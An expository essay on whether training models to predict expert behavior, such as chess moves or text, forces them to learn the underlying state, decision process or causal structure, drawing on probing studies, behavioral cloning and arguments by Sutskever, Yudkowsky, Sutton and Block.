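# Whether Predicting Expert Behavior at Scale Forces a Model to Learn Its Underlying Causes

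## What it means to learn the causes of expert behavior

A language model can learn to play passable chess from written game records alone. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models to predict the next character in 16 million games from the public site Lichess, each written as a string of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models were given no board, rules, or information about the pieces. After training, the larger model produced legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at about 1300 on the Elo scale of chess strength (the training games averaged 1690). The model was not reciting memorized games, since in a random sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

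A model that predicts legal moves in a board game may keep track of the board, or it may have learned many local patterns that usually give legal moves. The same uncertainty applies to the broader claim that a model trained on enough data to predict what experts do is forced to learn the causes of the experts' behavior. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "causes" covers and how strictly one reads "forced".

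### Prediction and imitation

Next-step prediction means training a model to assign high probability to the move, word or action that actually came next in a record. For a record $a_1, \dots, a_T$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the log loss:

$$-\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The loss on each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next step, and the formula has no terms for boards, plans or reasons. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6.

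Karvonen's models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each model takes in text as tokens, which are single characters here, and turns each token into a list of 512 numbers. Its 8 or 16 layers then revise the list at each position, partly by bringing in information from earlier positions. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A last step converts them into a probability for every possible next token.

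Behavioral cloning means training a model to predict an expert's next action from recorded behavior, then using the model to act. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) credits Donald Michie with coining the phrase in 1993 for capturing skills that crane operators or pilots can demonstrate but cannot fully describe. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to chess, training a transformer to take a description of the current position and output a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves. The loss was $-\log P_\theta(a^* \mid s)$, where $s$ is the position and $a^*$ the move that Stockfish rated best. Ordinary language-model pretraining is also behavioral cloning with the log loss, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains, where each token is an action and whoever wrote the text is the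 expert.

Unlike a model that only predicts finished records, a clone that acts can cause its own distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets later. During training, the history always comes from the expert, but once the clone acts, the history is its own. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot that closes its gripper slightly off-center may then receive camera images unlike any in the demonstrations. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how a clone becomes less accurate in unfamiliar states, which leads it into even less familiar ones.

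### Three things "causes" can mean

Learning the causes of expert behavior can mean learning the current state of the domain, such as a board position, and the rules by which it changes. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal et al., 2021) gives an example using notation that writes each move as a starting square and an ending square. After "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1", the model has to predict where the piece on f1, a bishop, goes. Predicting g1 suggests that the model has failed to track which piece is on f1, since bishops can't move sideways, while predicting g2 suggests that it has failed to track the pawn on that square.

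A *world model* is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state. The term has an older, stronger sense in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) used it for a learned model of an environment, where an agent can be trained inside the model. Chawla, Hall and Lovato point out in *MetaOthello* (2026) that interpretability researchers have largely settled on the first, weaker sense.

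Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the weaker sense exact. Let $w$ be a game, $\alpha(w)$ its written moves, $f_1$ the network's layers up to some point, and $\varphi(w)$ the position on the board. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$, usually a linear one, such that

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

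at least to a good approximation. They add conditions against trivial cases. No equally simple function should recover the position straight from the input, or the network has done nothing interesting. Nor should one recover it from the output, or the task itself demanded it. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark that trains models to output the whole game state after every move, falls on the wrong side of that last condition. It is a good test of whether an architecture can track a board, but it cannot show that predicting moves leads a model to do so. The definition also leaves out the effects of actions, so a network could meet it and still lack the rules.

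"Causes" can also mean the expert's decision process: what the expert notices, considers and prefers when choosing an action. Success at the task is weak evidence that a model has learned this process. Bratko describes a student who had learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart and then ran a learning program on two of his own recorded runs. The resulting controller, a clone of the student, worked well. But it reversed direction about five times as often as the student, who typically pushed in one direction for five to eight time steps before switching. Its pattern was closer to that of the classical textbook controller than to the student's. The student had earlier reported relying on how long a reading had been moving in the same direction. The clone's rules used only current values, so they could not have captured that part of the skill.

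*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a similar case involving goals. Flight controllers built from logs of pilots' simulator flights could take off, turn and land using rules that linked instrument readings to control movements, with no representation of any goal. Hand-written code decided when one stage of the flight ended and the next began. The controllers could fail entirely in situations outside the recorded range. Both cases involve small decision trees from decades ago, so they are weak evidence about what a transformer will learn, but they show that a clone can do an expert's job without doing it the way the expert does.

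The remaining meaning is learning causal structure, which is knowing which things depend on which, so that one can predict what would happen if one of them were changed. Making such a change, rather than observing it, is an intervention. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives conditions under which a prediction from records is also a prediction about interventions. Write $P(r' \mid r, a)$ for the probability of the next state $r'$ in cases where action $a$ occurred in state $r$, and $P(r' \mid r, do(a))$ for its probability when someone sets the action to $a$ from outside. The two are equal if every action in question has some chance of occurring in the state and nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the next state, as when actions are random.

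The rules of chess determine the position after bishop takes knight, regardless of who plays the move or why, but the result of the game also depends on the players. Suppose players who sacrifice a rook usually win, mostly because strong players are the ones who sacrifice rooks. A predictor can treat the sacrifice as a sign of strength and forecast the result correctly without representing what would happen if a beginner were told to give up a rook. Imitators can fail in a related way, called causal confusion, by relying on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

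A chess model could have any one of these without the others. A program that picks legal moves at random has the state and rules but no model of how players choose. Another model might capture what club players notice and prefer, yet get a knight's position wrong forty moves into a game. A third might represent that short clocks cause blunders and blunders cause losses, and so predict the effect of five extra minutes, without representing the board or a player's thinking. Finding a board position inside a network is therefore evidence that it represents the state. Concluding that it also represents players' reasoning, or can predict what would happen under different conditions, takes further argument.

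### Two readings of "forces"

The strong reading is that every accurate predictor must have learned the causes, so a single counterexample refutes it. Li and colleagues give one, a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the move sequence in a table. They say it seems unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game.

Nobody could build a complete lookup table for chess, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that no training set contains. Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorization for their own models on this ground. But a model that hasn't memorized its answers may still not understand the game. It could, for example, rely on heuristics, local rules of thumb that give the right answer in common cases but may fail in others.

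The weaker reading is that training on next-step prediction tends to make a model learn the causes, perhaps because representing the board is the most efficient way for a network of limited size to lower its loss. The fact that someone could write a table by hand doesn't refute this, because the claim is about what trained networks contain, how often, and on what data. The answer may well differ between chess and medicine. Theory doesn't guarantee the tendency in general. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) describes a case in which next-token prediction fails to learn anything useful even though a good model is available and optimization is perfect. The paper studies misspecification, where no model in the family under training exactly matches the source of the data. This is surely the normal situation when the source is a human expert.

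### Probes and activation edits

Testing the weaker reading requires looking inside networks. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a model's activations. Karvonen trained one for each square of the chessboard to classify its contents as one of 13 options (empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side). Each probe just multiplies the 512 activations by a table of weights and turns the results into probabilities. On games that neither the model nor the probes had trained on, the best set of probes got 99.6% of squares right. The baseline, from the same procedure on a network with random weights, was 74.7%. Many squares are empty, so a probe can do fairly well by guessing "empty".

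A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model represents it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

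Sometimes the information a probe finds was already in the input. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran well-known probing studies using static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text, without any network processing. The vectors predicted the coordinates of places and historical figures' years of death with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) between 0.42 and 0.59. Language models do better, at around 0.9 for places, but a good part of what looked like an internal map was available from word associations.

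A decoder sometimes computes the state itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a control experiment in which an elaborate decoder recovered the state of simple stories with 98.1% accuracy from a language model's activations, and with 98.5% accuracy from the raw input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. This concern applies much less to Karvonen's linear probes, because the position is not a linear function of the moves.

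Sometimes a network also contains information it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this and the reverse in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations corresponding to the objects, but swapping those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, though probes could read little of the count from them.

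The swap is an activation edit, which changes a model's internal activations to test whether its output changes as expected. Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted from the activations the direction a probe had found for "my pawn on c2". He left the written game unchanged and sampled five more moves. If the model uses the representation, those moves should be legal on a board without that piece. Across 5,000 positions, 92.0% of them were legal on that board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edit also made the other pawns less distinct, but such a large increase is hard to explain if the model doesn't use its internal representation of the board.

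Later work complicates this. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and concluded that in most of them the decoded board has no causal effect on the next move. The activation changes that would improve the probe's reading were almost unrelated to those that would improve the move prediction. But their probes read the last layer, and Karvonen's successful edits were concentrated in earlier ones. When he edited a single layer of his smaller model, 85.5% of the resulting moves were legal at the best middle layer and 42.5% at the last, barely above the 41.0% with no edit. The board may well affect the move in the middle layers and still be decodable, but no longer used, in the last.

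An activation edit is also easy to confuse with an intervention in the domain being modeled, such as chess. The edit changes something in the network, so it shows what depends on what inside the network, but not whether the network contains the causal structure of chess or of anything else.

### Why the evidence comes from small models

Most of the relevant experiments use models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, partly because of cost and partly because the leading models learn from more than prediction. Developers train the leading models of 2026 in stages. Next-token prediction comes first and is still the main method for the imitation part of training, as *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.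 The model therefore learns from the results of its own actions, which no archive of expert behavior contains. If it then plans well or answers what-if questions correctly, nobody can tell how much of that ability came from prediction.

Using strong chess programs as evidence raises the same problem, because they were not trained only on prediction. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero were trained by reinforcement learning on games against themselves. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the language model that Ruoss and colleagues include for comparison, was trained on prediction and then instruction-tuned.

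Studying a small model trained only on prediction removes that ambiguity. The experimenter has the complete training set, which let Karvonen check for memorized games, and in a board game the experimenter can score a probe against the exact state of the board. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves, became the standard case for these reasons. Small models also need little enough compute that researchers can train several, varying one thing at a time. Karvonen's 25-million-parameter model took 72 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card.

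Millière and Buckner caution that toy models may differ from large ones in architecture, training objective and data as well as in size. Chess and Othello are also unusually favorable test cases for the hypothesis, because a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a doctor's prescriptions do not determine the patient's state.

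## The argument that accurate prediction requires modeling what produced the behavior

The best-known version of the claim is about ordinary text rather than board games. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that a model trained to predict what people write might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed. He said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality" that produced it. In his view, a model that compresses the statistics of human behavior has to work out what produces them. People behave as they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he thought a model could deduce all of these from predicting tokens. It might then even extrapolate to how a person wiser than anyone in its data would behave. Chess models that outplay the players they copied are a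 natural test of this further step.

Twelve days earlier, Sutskever had explained the idea with a detective novel in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which Alan Thompson published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). The novel has a complicated plot, and on the last page the detective is about to name the criminal. Sutskever argued that the better a model predicts that name, the better it has understood the book. He called text "a projection of the world" and argued that the more accurately a model predicts it, the better the model understands the world and people's motives.

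Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, took the argument further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so the intelligence of the people who wrote the text doesn't limit how difficult the task is. Suppose a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Its writer could pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". A predictor reading from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict what follows. Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to manage this for large primes.

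Neither of them sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Next-step prediction rewards a model for matching the true probability of each step, given everything that came before it.
2. Most histories are new, so a model can't match those probabilities by storing past cases.
3. It therefore needs a compact way of computing them, and the most compact way to compute what people do is to model what made them do it.
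4. Training a large network on enough data brings it close to the best possible predictions.

If all four hold, a large network trained on enough expert behavior will model the situation the experts faced and how they thought about it.

### What the log loss rewards

Suppose an expert in a certain situation plays A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and nothing in the record helps to tell which is coming. Write $p$ for these true probabilities and $q$ for the model's. The average log loss, known as the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

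$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) \;+\; \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data. It does not contain $q$, so no model can reduce it. The other term is the divergence of the model from the truth, and it is never negative. To see why, use the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Putting $x = q(a)/p(a)$ and averaging over the actions gives

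$$\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \;\le\; \sum_a \big(q(a) - p(a)\big) = 0$$

The left side is the divergence with its sign reversed. The divergence is therefore at least zero, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ for every action. For the expert above, the numbers come out as follows:

| Model's probability for A | Average loss | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
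| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

A model that assigns probability 0.9 to the expert's favorite of two moves has a higher loss than one that assigns 0.5 to each, if the expert plays the other move often enough. To minimize its loss, a model has to predict both the expert's usual move and how often the expert departs from it.

A frequency can have more than one cause. The 0.7 might come from experts who each vary their play, or from a population in which 70% always play A and 30% always play B. The best prediction for the first choice in a record is the same in both cases, but the best predictions for later choices can differ. Among the experts with fixed habits, one choice reveals all the later ones, so the lowest possible loss on the next choice is zero, while a model that keeps predicting 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611. Here a model must pick up a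 fact about who produced the record to reach the lower loss, and this is the mechanism behind Sutskever's claim.

In 2017, Alec Radford at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, 82 million of them according to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis, 2024). One neuron tracked whether a review was favorable, although the network hadn't been explicitly trained to do this. Angry and happy customers write different things next, so tracking their mood improves the network's predictions. It is less clear how much the neuron reveals about the reviewer, because a favorable tone is already visible in the preceding words, and a running tally of pleasant and unpleasant words would capture a good part of it.

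### Why storing past cases is not enough

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block roughly counts the possible conversations. George Miller had estimated that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and an hour of conversation takes 100 sentences, there are $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible conversations. Huang, in his talk with Sutskever, mentioned an estimate of 4 to 20 trillion useful tokens in the world's text, or around $10^{13}$. However one adjusts the assumptions, nearly every long history is missing from the training data. For those histories, a predictor that only stores cases can use only overall frequencies, and its loss stays well above the entropy. Language models do memorize some passages, especially those repeated in the data, but this helps only where text repeats.

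Block made the count to defend a thought experiment in which a machine does store everything. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. In the thought experiment, a very large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions are all sensible. The team might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the person types again, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences so far, picks one, and types its fourth. The machine would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the cleverness in its replies belongs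 to the people who wrote them.

If the machine stored probabilities instead of replies, it would be a perfect predictor, with zero divergence, but it would have no model of Aunt Bertha or of anything she talks about. Like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, it is a counterexample to the strong reading of the claim.

One might object that nobody could build it. Block replies that a logically possible machine is enough, because he is attacking a definition, and he adds that it might be physically possible too, for instance if matter is infinitely divisible. The claim about prediction concerns what training actually produces, so for that claim physical limits matter a great deal. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. He took speech to carry 5 bits per word at 200 words a minute, or about 16.7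 bits a second. The number of conversations the machine has to store then doubles every 0.06 seconds. If $\alpha$ is the number of bits that fit in a sphere of unit radius and $\beta$ the rate of speech in bits per second, a store of radius $r$ lasts for

$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

The length of conversation a store can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size, so a larger store hardly helps. With one bit in every Planck volume, which Shieber calls a gross overestimate, a store as large as the universe could cover 36.6 seconds, and one with ten times that radius could cover 37.2. The speed of light lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, because a signal from the far side of a larger store would arrive too late for the reply. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimeter, could cover 5.6 seconds.

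This strongly supports the premise about storage. Anything that predicts a long conversation well is computing its predictions rather than looking them up, but the computation doesn't have to involve understanding. Block suggests that a hybrid of a fairly small store of conversations and a set of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot might do as well as the average bored and distracted human. He also describes a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, which requires storing almost nothing and no understanding of chess. A network trained on old games has no live grandmaster to copy, but it may well use a set of tricks.

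### Whether the shortest description is the cause

Sutskever told Huang that OpenAI's early work was partly a bet on compression. He argued that a model that compresses data really well must "extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". Compression is closely related to log loss, because a standard coding scheme can use a model to store a step in about $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability the model gave that step. With the right probabilities, 1,000 choices by the 70/30 expert take about 881 bits, compared with 1,000 bits under a coin-toss model. Better prediction makes the file smaller, but the model has to be stored too, so the shortest total description requires a model that is both compact and accurate.

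The compact model need not describe the cause. Suppose a clerk adds the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one after another, and writes down the total. For $n = 100$, the clerk performs 99 additions and writes 5050. The formula $n(n+1)/2$ predicts every total and is shorter than any description of the clerk's procedure, but it doesn't represent any of the steps the clerk took. If the clerk sometimes forgets to carry a digit, the formula gets those totals wrong, and a predictor can anticipate them only by representing the additions column by column. An expert's mistakes can therefore reveal more about the decision process than the correct answers do.

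Yudkowsky's essay also discusses errors at length. It argues that GPT models learn to predict human errors rather than to make them, much as an actress might guess which mistakes her character would make without being prone to them herself. A reply posted under the essay separates systematic errors from random ones. Emulating the process that led to a systematic error is often the simplest way to predict it, whereas predicting someone's random slips would be like predicting lottery numbers. That seems right, and it limits the premise, because modeling the expert's reasoning helps only where that reasoning leaves a regular pattern in the record that no simpler rule explains.

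A model could represent exactly how the list of primes was produced, by someone choosing two primes and multiplying them, and still predict the list badly, because predicting it from left to right requires running that process backward. So modeling the cause isn't always enough for accurate prediction, and the clerk's formula shows that it isn't always necessary either. Yudkowsky would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking the way people do, since predicting people is a different task from being a person. In Sutskever's version, the model recovers people's thoughts. The two views are compatible, because a model can represent a thought without thinking in the same way, but only Sutskever's bears directly on the experts' decision process.

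It is also unclear which cause the premise refers to. Another of Block's imaginary devices predicts what a person will say by calculating the paths of all the elementary particles in their body. It literally models what produced the behavior, yet no step of its calculation refers to a belief or a plan. Its description is far too long for compression to favor, but the example shows that "what produced the behavior" can mean something quite different from the expert's reasons.

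### How close training comes to the optimum

The decomposition of the log loss describes the best possible predictor, and the reply under Yudkowsky's essay focuses on how far real systems are from that. It grants that predicting all the text on the internet is unboundedly difficult in the limit, but disputes that this tells anyone much about what a given network will learn. Some people are strongly motivated to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, but that doesn't show they have any ability to do it. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that hears someone making up nonsense words and gives 20% probability to the next one being "mongo". The reply argues that a mind with limited resources would devote almost none of them to modeling such strings, because brains and networks both have to ration computation and use it where it lowers prediction error the most for the amount used.

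Another comment in the same discussion illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing it perfectly requires breaking the encryption. A trained network would presumably learn nothing about the code and win a third of its games. Guessing the opponent's move gives a log loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, while the minimum is zero. The whole difference is divergence, and it would remain through any realistic amount of training, because understanding the code a little better doesn't improve the guess.

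Sutskever's detective novel is a more favorable case. With six equally likely suspects, the loss on the criminal's name is $\ln 6$, or 1.79. A model that uses two solid alibis to rule out suspects is down to four, and its loss falls to 1.39. Each further clue it understands lowers the loss again, so training can proceed in small steps, which makes his claim about degrees of understanding plausible. But simpler rules also lower the loss. Someone who has read a lot of mysteries knows that the first person the police arrest is seldom guilty, and can use that without following the plot. The incentive is also small. In a novel of 100,000 words, going from a blind guess among six names to certainty about one improves the average loss per word by about 0.00002. Grammar, spelling and the characters' ways of speaking affect the loss far more, so a network would probably learn those long before it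 learned to identify the criminal.

Computation is also limited. Yudkowsky observes that an author may have spent months on the ending, whereas the network has a fixed number of layers to predict each token. He takes this as a sign of how demanding the task is, but it is equally a reason to expect the network to rely on approximations.

### Predicting what people say and predicting what happens

In September 2025, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel put the argument to Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Patel suggested that emulating trillions of tokens of internet text must require building a world model. Sutton disagreed, saying that language models are "mimicking things that have a model of the world: people" and that they can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. Patel replied that next-token prediction consists of guessing what comes next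 and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, which is an action and not the world's response to one.

That description is fair for a model in conversation with a user, but it fits training less well. Internet text includes news reports and the results sections of scientific papers, two of Yudkowsky's examples, in which the next words depend on what happened. The same is true of chess records. Karvonen's models predicted both players' moves, so half of what they predicted was, from White's point of view, the world's response. Training also adjusted the models in response to every unexpected move. Sutton's complaint that models aren't surprised by anything applies once training stops, and it concerns whether they continue to learn, not what they learned from prediction.

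Sutton's objection has more force for causal structure. "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them," he told Patel. A learner that acts can try something and see what happens, while a predictor has only the results of other people's actions that someone wrote down. It may learn a great deal about the world from that record, but always by way of people. Sutskever had told Huang that networks trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, because information about the visual world slowly leaks into text. Sutton could accept the example and say that the network has learned how people talk about colors.

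By November 2025, Sutskever's own wording had moved a little in this direction. In *Ilya Sutskever*, another interview with Patel, he described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text" and said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes the models make. He compared the models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, rather than one who does well at it after 100. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. As an example of the models' failures, he described a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing another, then fixes that one by restoring the first.

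Sutskever was describing the models of late 2025, and later ones are much better programmers, so the bug example is probably out of date. He also suspected that reinforcement learning was partly to blame, with companies choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, so the failures he described can't be attributed to prediction alone. Still, if reaching low loss on human text gave a model an understanding of how people think, we would expect that understanding to carry over to new problems roughly as it does in people. By his account it carried over very poorly, which suggests that training had stopped well short of the ideal predictor in his 2023 argument, or that it had lowered the loss in other ways.

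### The training task and the trained system

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) distinguishes the process that shaped a system from what the system does. Alexander argues that critics confuse the two when they make the common objection that a language model cannot understand anything because it only predicts the next token. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a math problem is not thinking about either. Many neuroscientists also favor a theory that the brain learns within a lifetime largely by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn addition partly because nothing else predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child has still learned addition. Next-token prediction likewise shapes a network without describing what the network does inside.

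His concrete example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The network has to track its position in the line to do this well. A separate feature for each possible character count would use a lot of the network's capacity, and a single feature that grows with the count would be too coarse. The network instead represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with the expected line length by rotating one curve against the other. This mechanism does not resemble a table of which tokens tend to follow which.

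The example supports the original argument better than a general appeal to levels does. Line breaks in such text follow a simple rule: a word that doesn't fit on the current line goes on the next. The network tracks quantities that the rule uses, so it learned something close to the process that produced the text. But conditions were about as favorable as they could be. The rule was fixed, and each document collection contained thousands of examples of it. Everything the rule depends on was also visible in the text, whereas most of an expert's reasons for a move or a prescription are not.

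Alexander's distinction answers the critics, because the simplicity of the training task does not limit how sophisticated the trained system can be. It is less useful for inferring what is inside the system from how well it predicts. Alexander says only that the contents "probably" look like a world model, and his comparison with evolution gives a reason for that caution. He notes that a monk who takes a vow of celibacy is using a brain that evolution optimized for reproduction, in circumstances far from those that shaped it. Evolution gave him faculties that usually led to reproduction but in his case do not. Training that selects for accurate prediction could likewise leave a network with heuristics that fail on unfamiliar records.

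## What a low prediction error guarantees

We can say exactly what perfect prediction guarantees in a domain with fixed rules and finitely many states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for deterministic finite automata in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Such an automaton has a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state, or a rejection, for each state and possible step. Board games fit this description, as does driving in a city, where the state combines the current intersection and the destination, and the steps are turns.

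A model allows a step after some history if it gives that step a probability above zero. Its next-step predictions are exact if, after every legal history, it allows exactly the legal next steps. It recovers the automaton if, after every legal history, it allows exactly the legal continuations of any length. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if its next-step predictions are exact.

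A model that allows exactly the legal continuations of every legal history also allows exactly the legal next steps, because a single step is a continuation of length one. The converse also holds. Suppose the model allows exactly the legal next steps after every legal history. If a continuation is legal, each of its steps is legal in the state that the earlier steps lead to, so the model allows every step and therefore the whole continuation. If a continuation is illegal, it has a first illegal step. Everything before that step is legal, so the model gives the step a probability of zero and rules out the continuation.

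Predicting one step at a time is therefore enough to capture the rules, provided the model identifies exactly which moves are legal after every legal history. This guarantee covers only the model's outputs, so a complete lookup table would meet it. It also concerns which moves are legal rather than which ones experts choose. If experts never make a certain legal move, a perfect predictor of their play would fail the condition, because it would give that move a probability of zero.

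No real transformer strictly meets the condition, because it gives every token a nonzero probability. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a step as allowed only if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. Balogh and Jelasity object that any such threshold is ad hoc. They test instead for soundness, which means that the model never predicts an illegal step after a legal sequence. This test needs no threshold, but it is weaker, since a model would pass even if it predicted only one of several legal steps each time.

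### When predictions are nearly right

The guarantee can fail completely when a model's predictions are only nearly perfect. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. They may choose any column that isn't full, and they continue until the grid is full. The state is the number of disks in each column. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. But each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so all seven are open in $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3%, of the possible states, and in those states every move the model predicts is legal. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the model's log loss in those states is also the lowest possible.

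John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that, for any two states in the smallest automaton for a set of rules, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one state and illegal from the other. But that sequence can be very long. If column 1 of a grid holds a thousand disks, an empty grid and a grid with one disk in that column differ only when a thousandth disk is added to it. Vafa and colleagues give a pair of boards for which the shortest distinguishing sequence has four moves, while about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. A test of single next moves will almost never find the difference.

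They built two measures on this idea, compression and distinction. Both can be shown by hand in a version of the game with two columns and three rows. Suppose a model relies on a heuristic that treats a column as full only if the last three moves all went there.

Compression tests whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. The histories 1 2 and 2 1 both leave one disk in each column. The continuation 1 1 1 is illegal after either, because column 1 would need to hold four disks. After 2 1, the heuristic rejects the last move of the continuation because the previous three moves all went to column 1. After 1 2, it accepts that move because one of the previous three went to column 2. The model therefore treats the same board differently depending on the history, and scores zero for that state.

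Distinction tests whether a model separates histories that lead to different states. The histories 1 2 and 1 1 lead to different boards. Six continuations are legal after 1 2 but have an illegal last move after 1 1: 1 1, 1 2 1, 2 1 1, 1 2 2 1, 2 1 2 1 and 2 2 1 1. The heuristic detects only the first of these, so its recall, the share of true differences it finds, is one sixth. The board-ignoring model has a recall of zero for every pair of boards. Distinction also has a precision score, the share of a model's predicted differences that are real.

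The length of the continuations also matters in practice. One transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on routes through Manhattan scored 100% on compression when they tested single turns, but 50% when they tested full continuations.

### The price of a rare mistake

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how weakly training may push a model from a good heuristic to the actual rule. Suppose the heuristic gives the same predictions as the rule in 999 positions out of 1,000. In the remaining one, the right move is certain, but the heuristic gives it a probability of only 0.1. The heuristic's extra loss per move is

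$$\frac{1}{1000} \times (-\ln 0.1) \approx 0.0023 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. For comparison, take the expert from the previous section who plays A 70% of the time. A model that predicts 73% for that expert has an extra loss of 0.0022. Correcting this slight misjudgment of an everyday choice would lower the loss about as much as learning the missing rule. The model can also recover most of the 0.0023 without the rule. If it recognizes the awkward positions well enough to hedge, and gives the right move a probability of 0.5, the extra loss falls to 0.0007.

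More data of the same kind leaves the average at 0.0023 nats per move, but the evidence for the rule accumulates. A million moves contain about 1,000 failures, which add 2,300 nats to the heuristic's total loss. Under the compression argument, if describing the missing rule takes 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, including it shortens the total description after about 300,000 moves. A failure a hundred times as rare would need 30 million. A larger dataset therefore favors learning rarer cases, though there are always some that are rarer still, and training must also find the improvement. Changing the mix of data can have a much larger effect. If the awkward positions made up a tenth of the records, the heuristic would add 0.23 nats of loss per move, and training would strongly favor replacing it.

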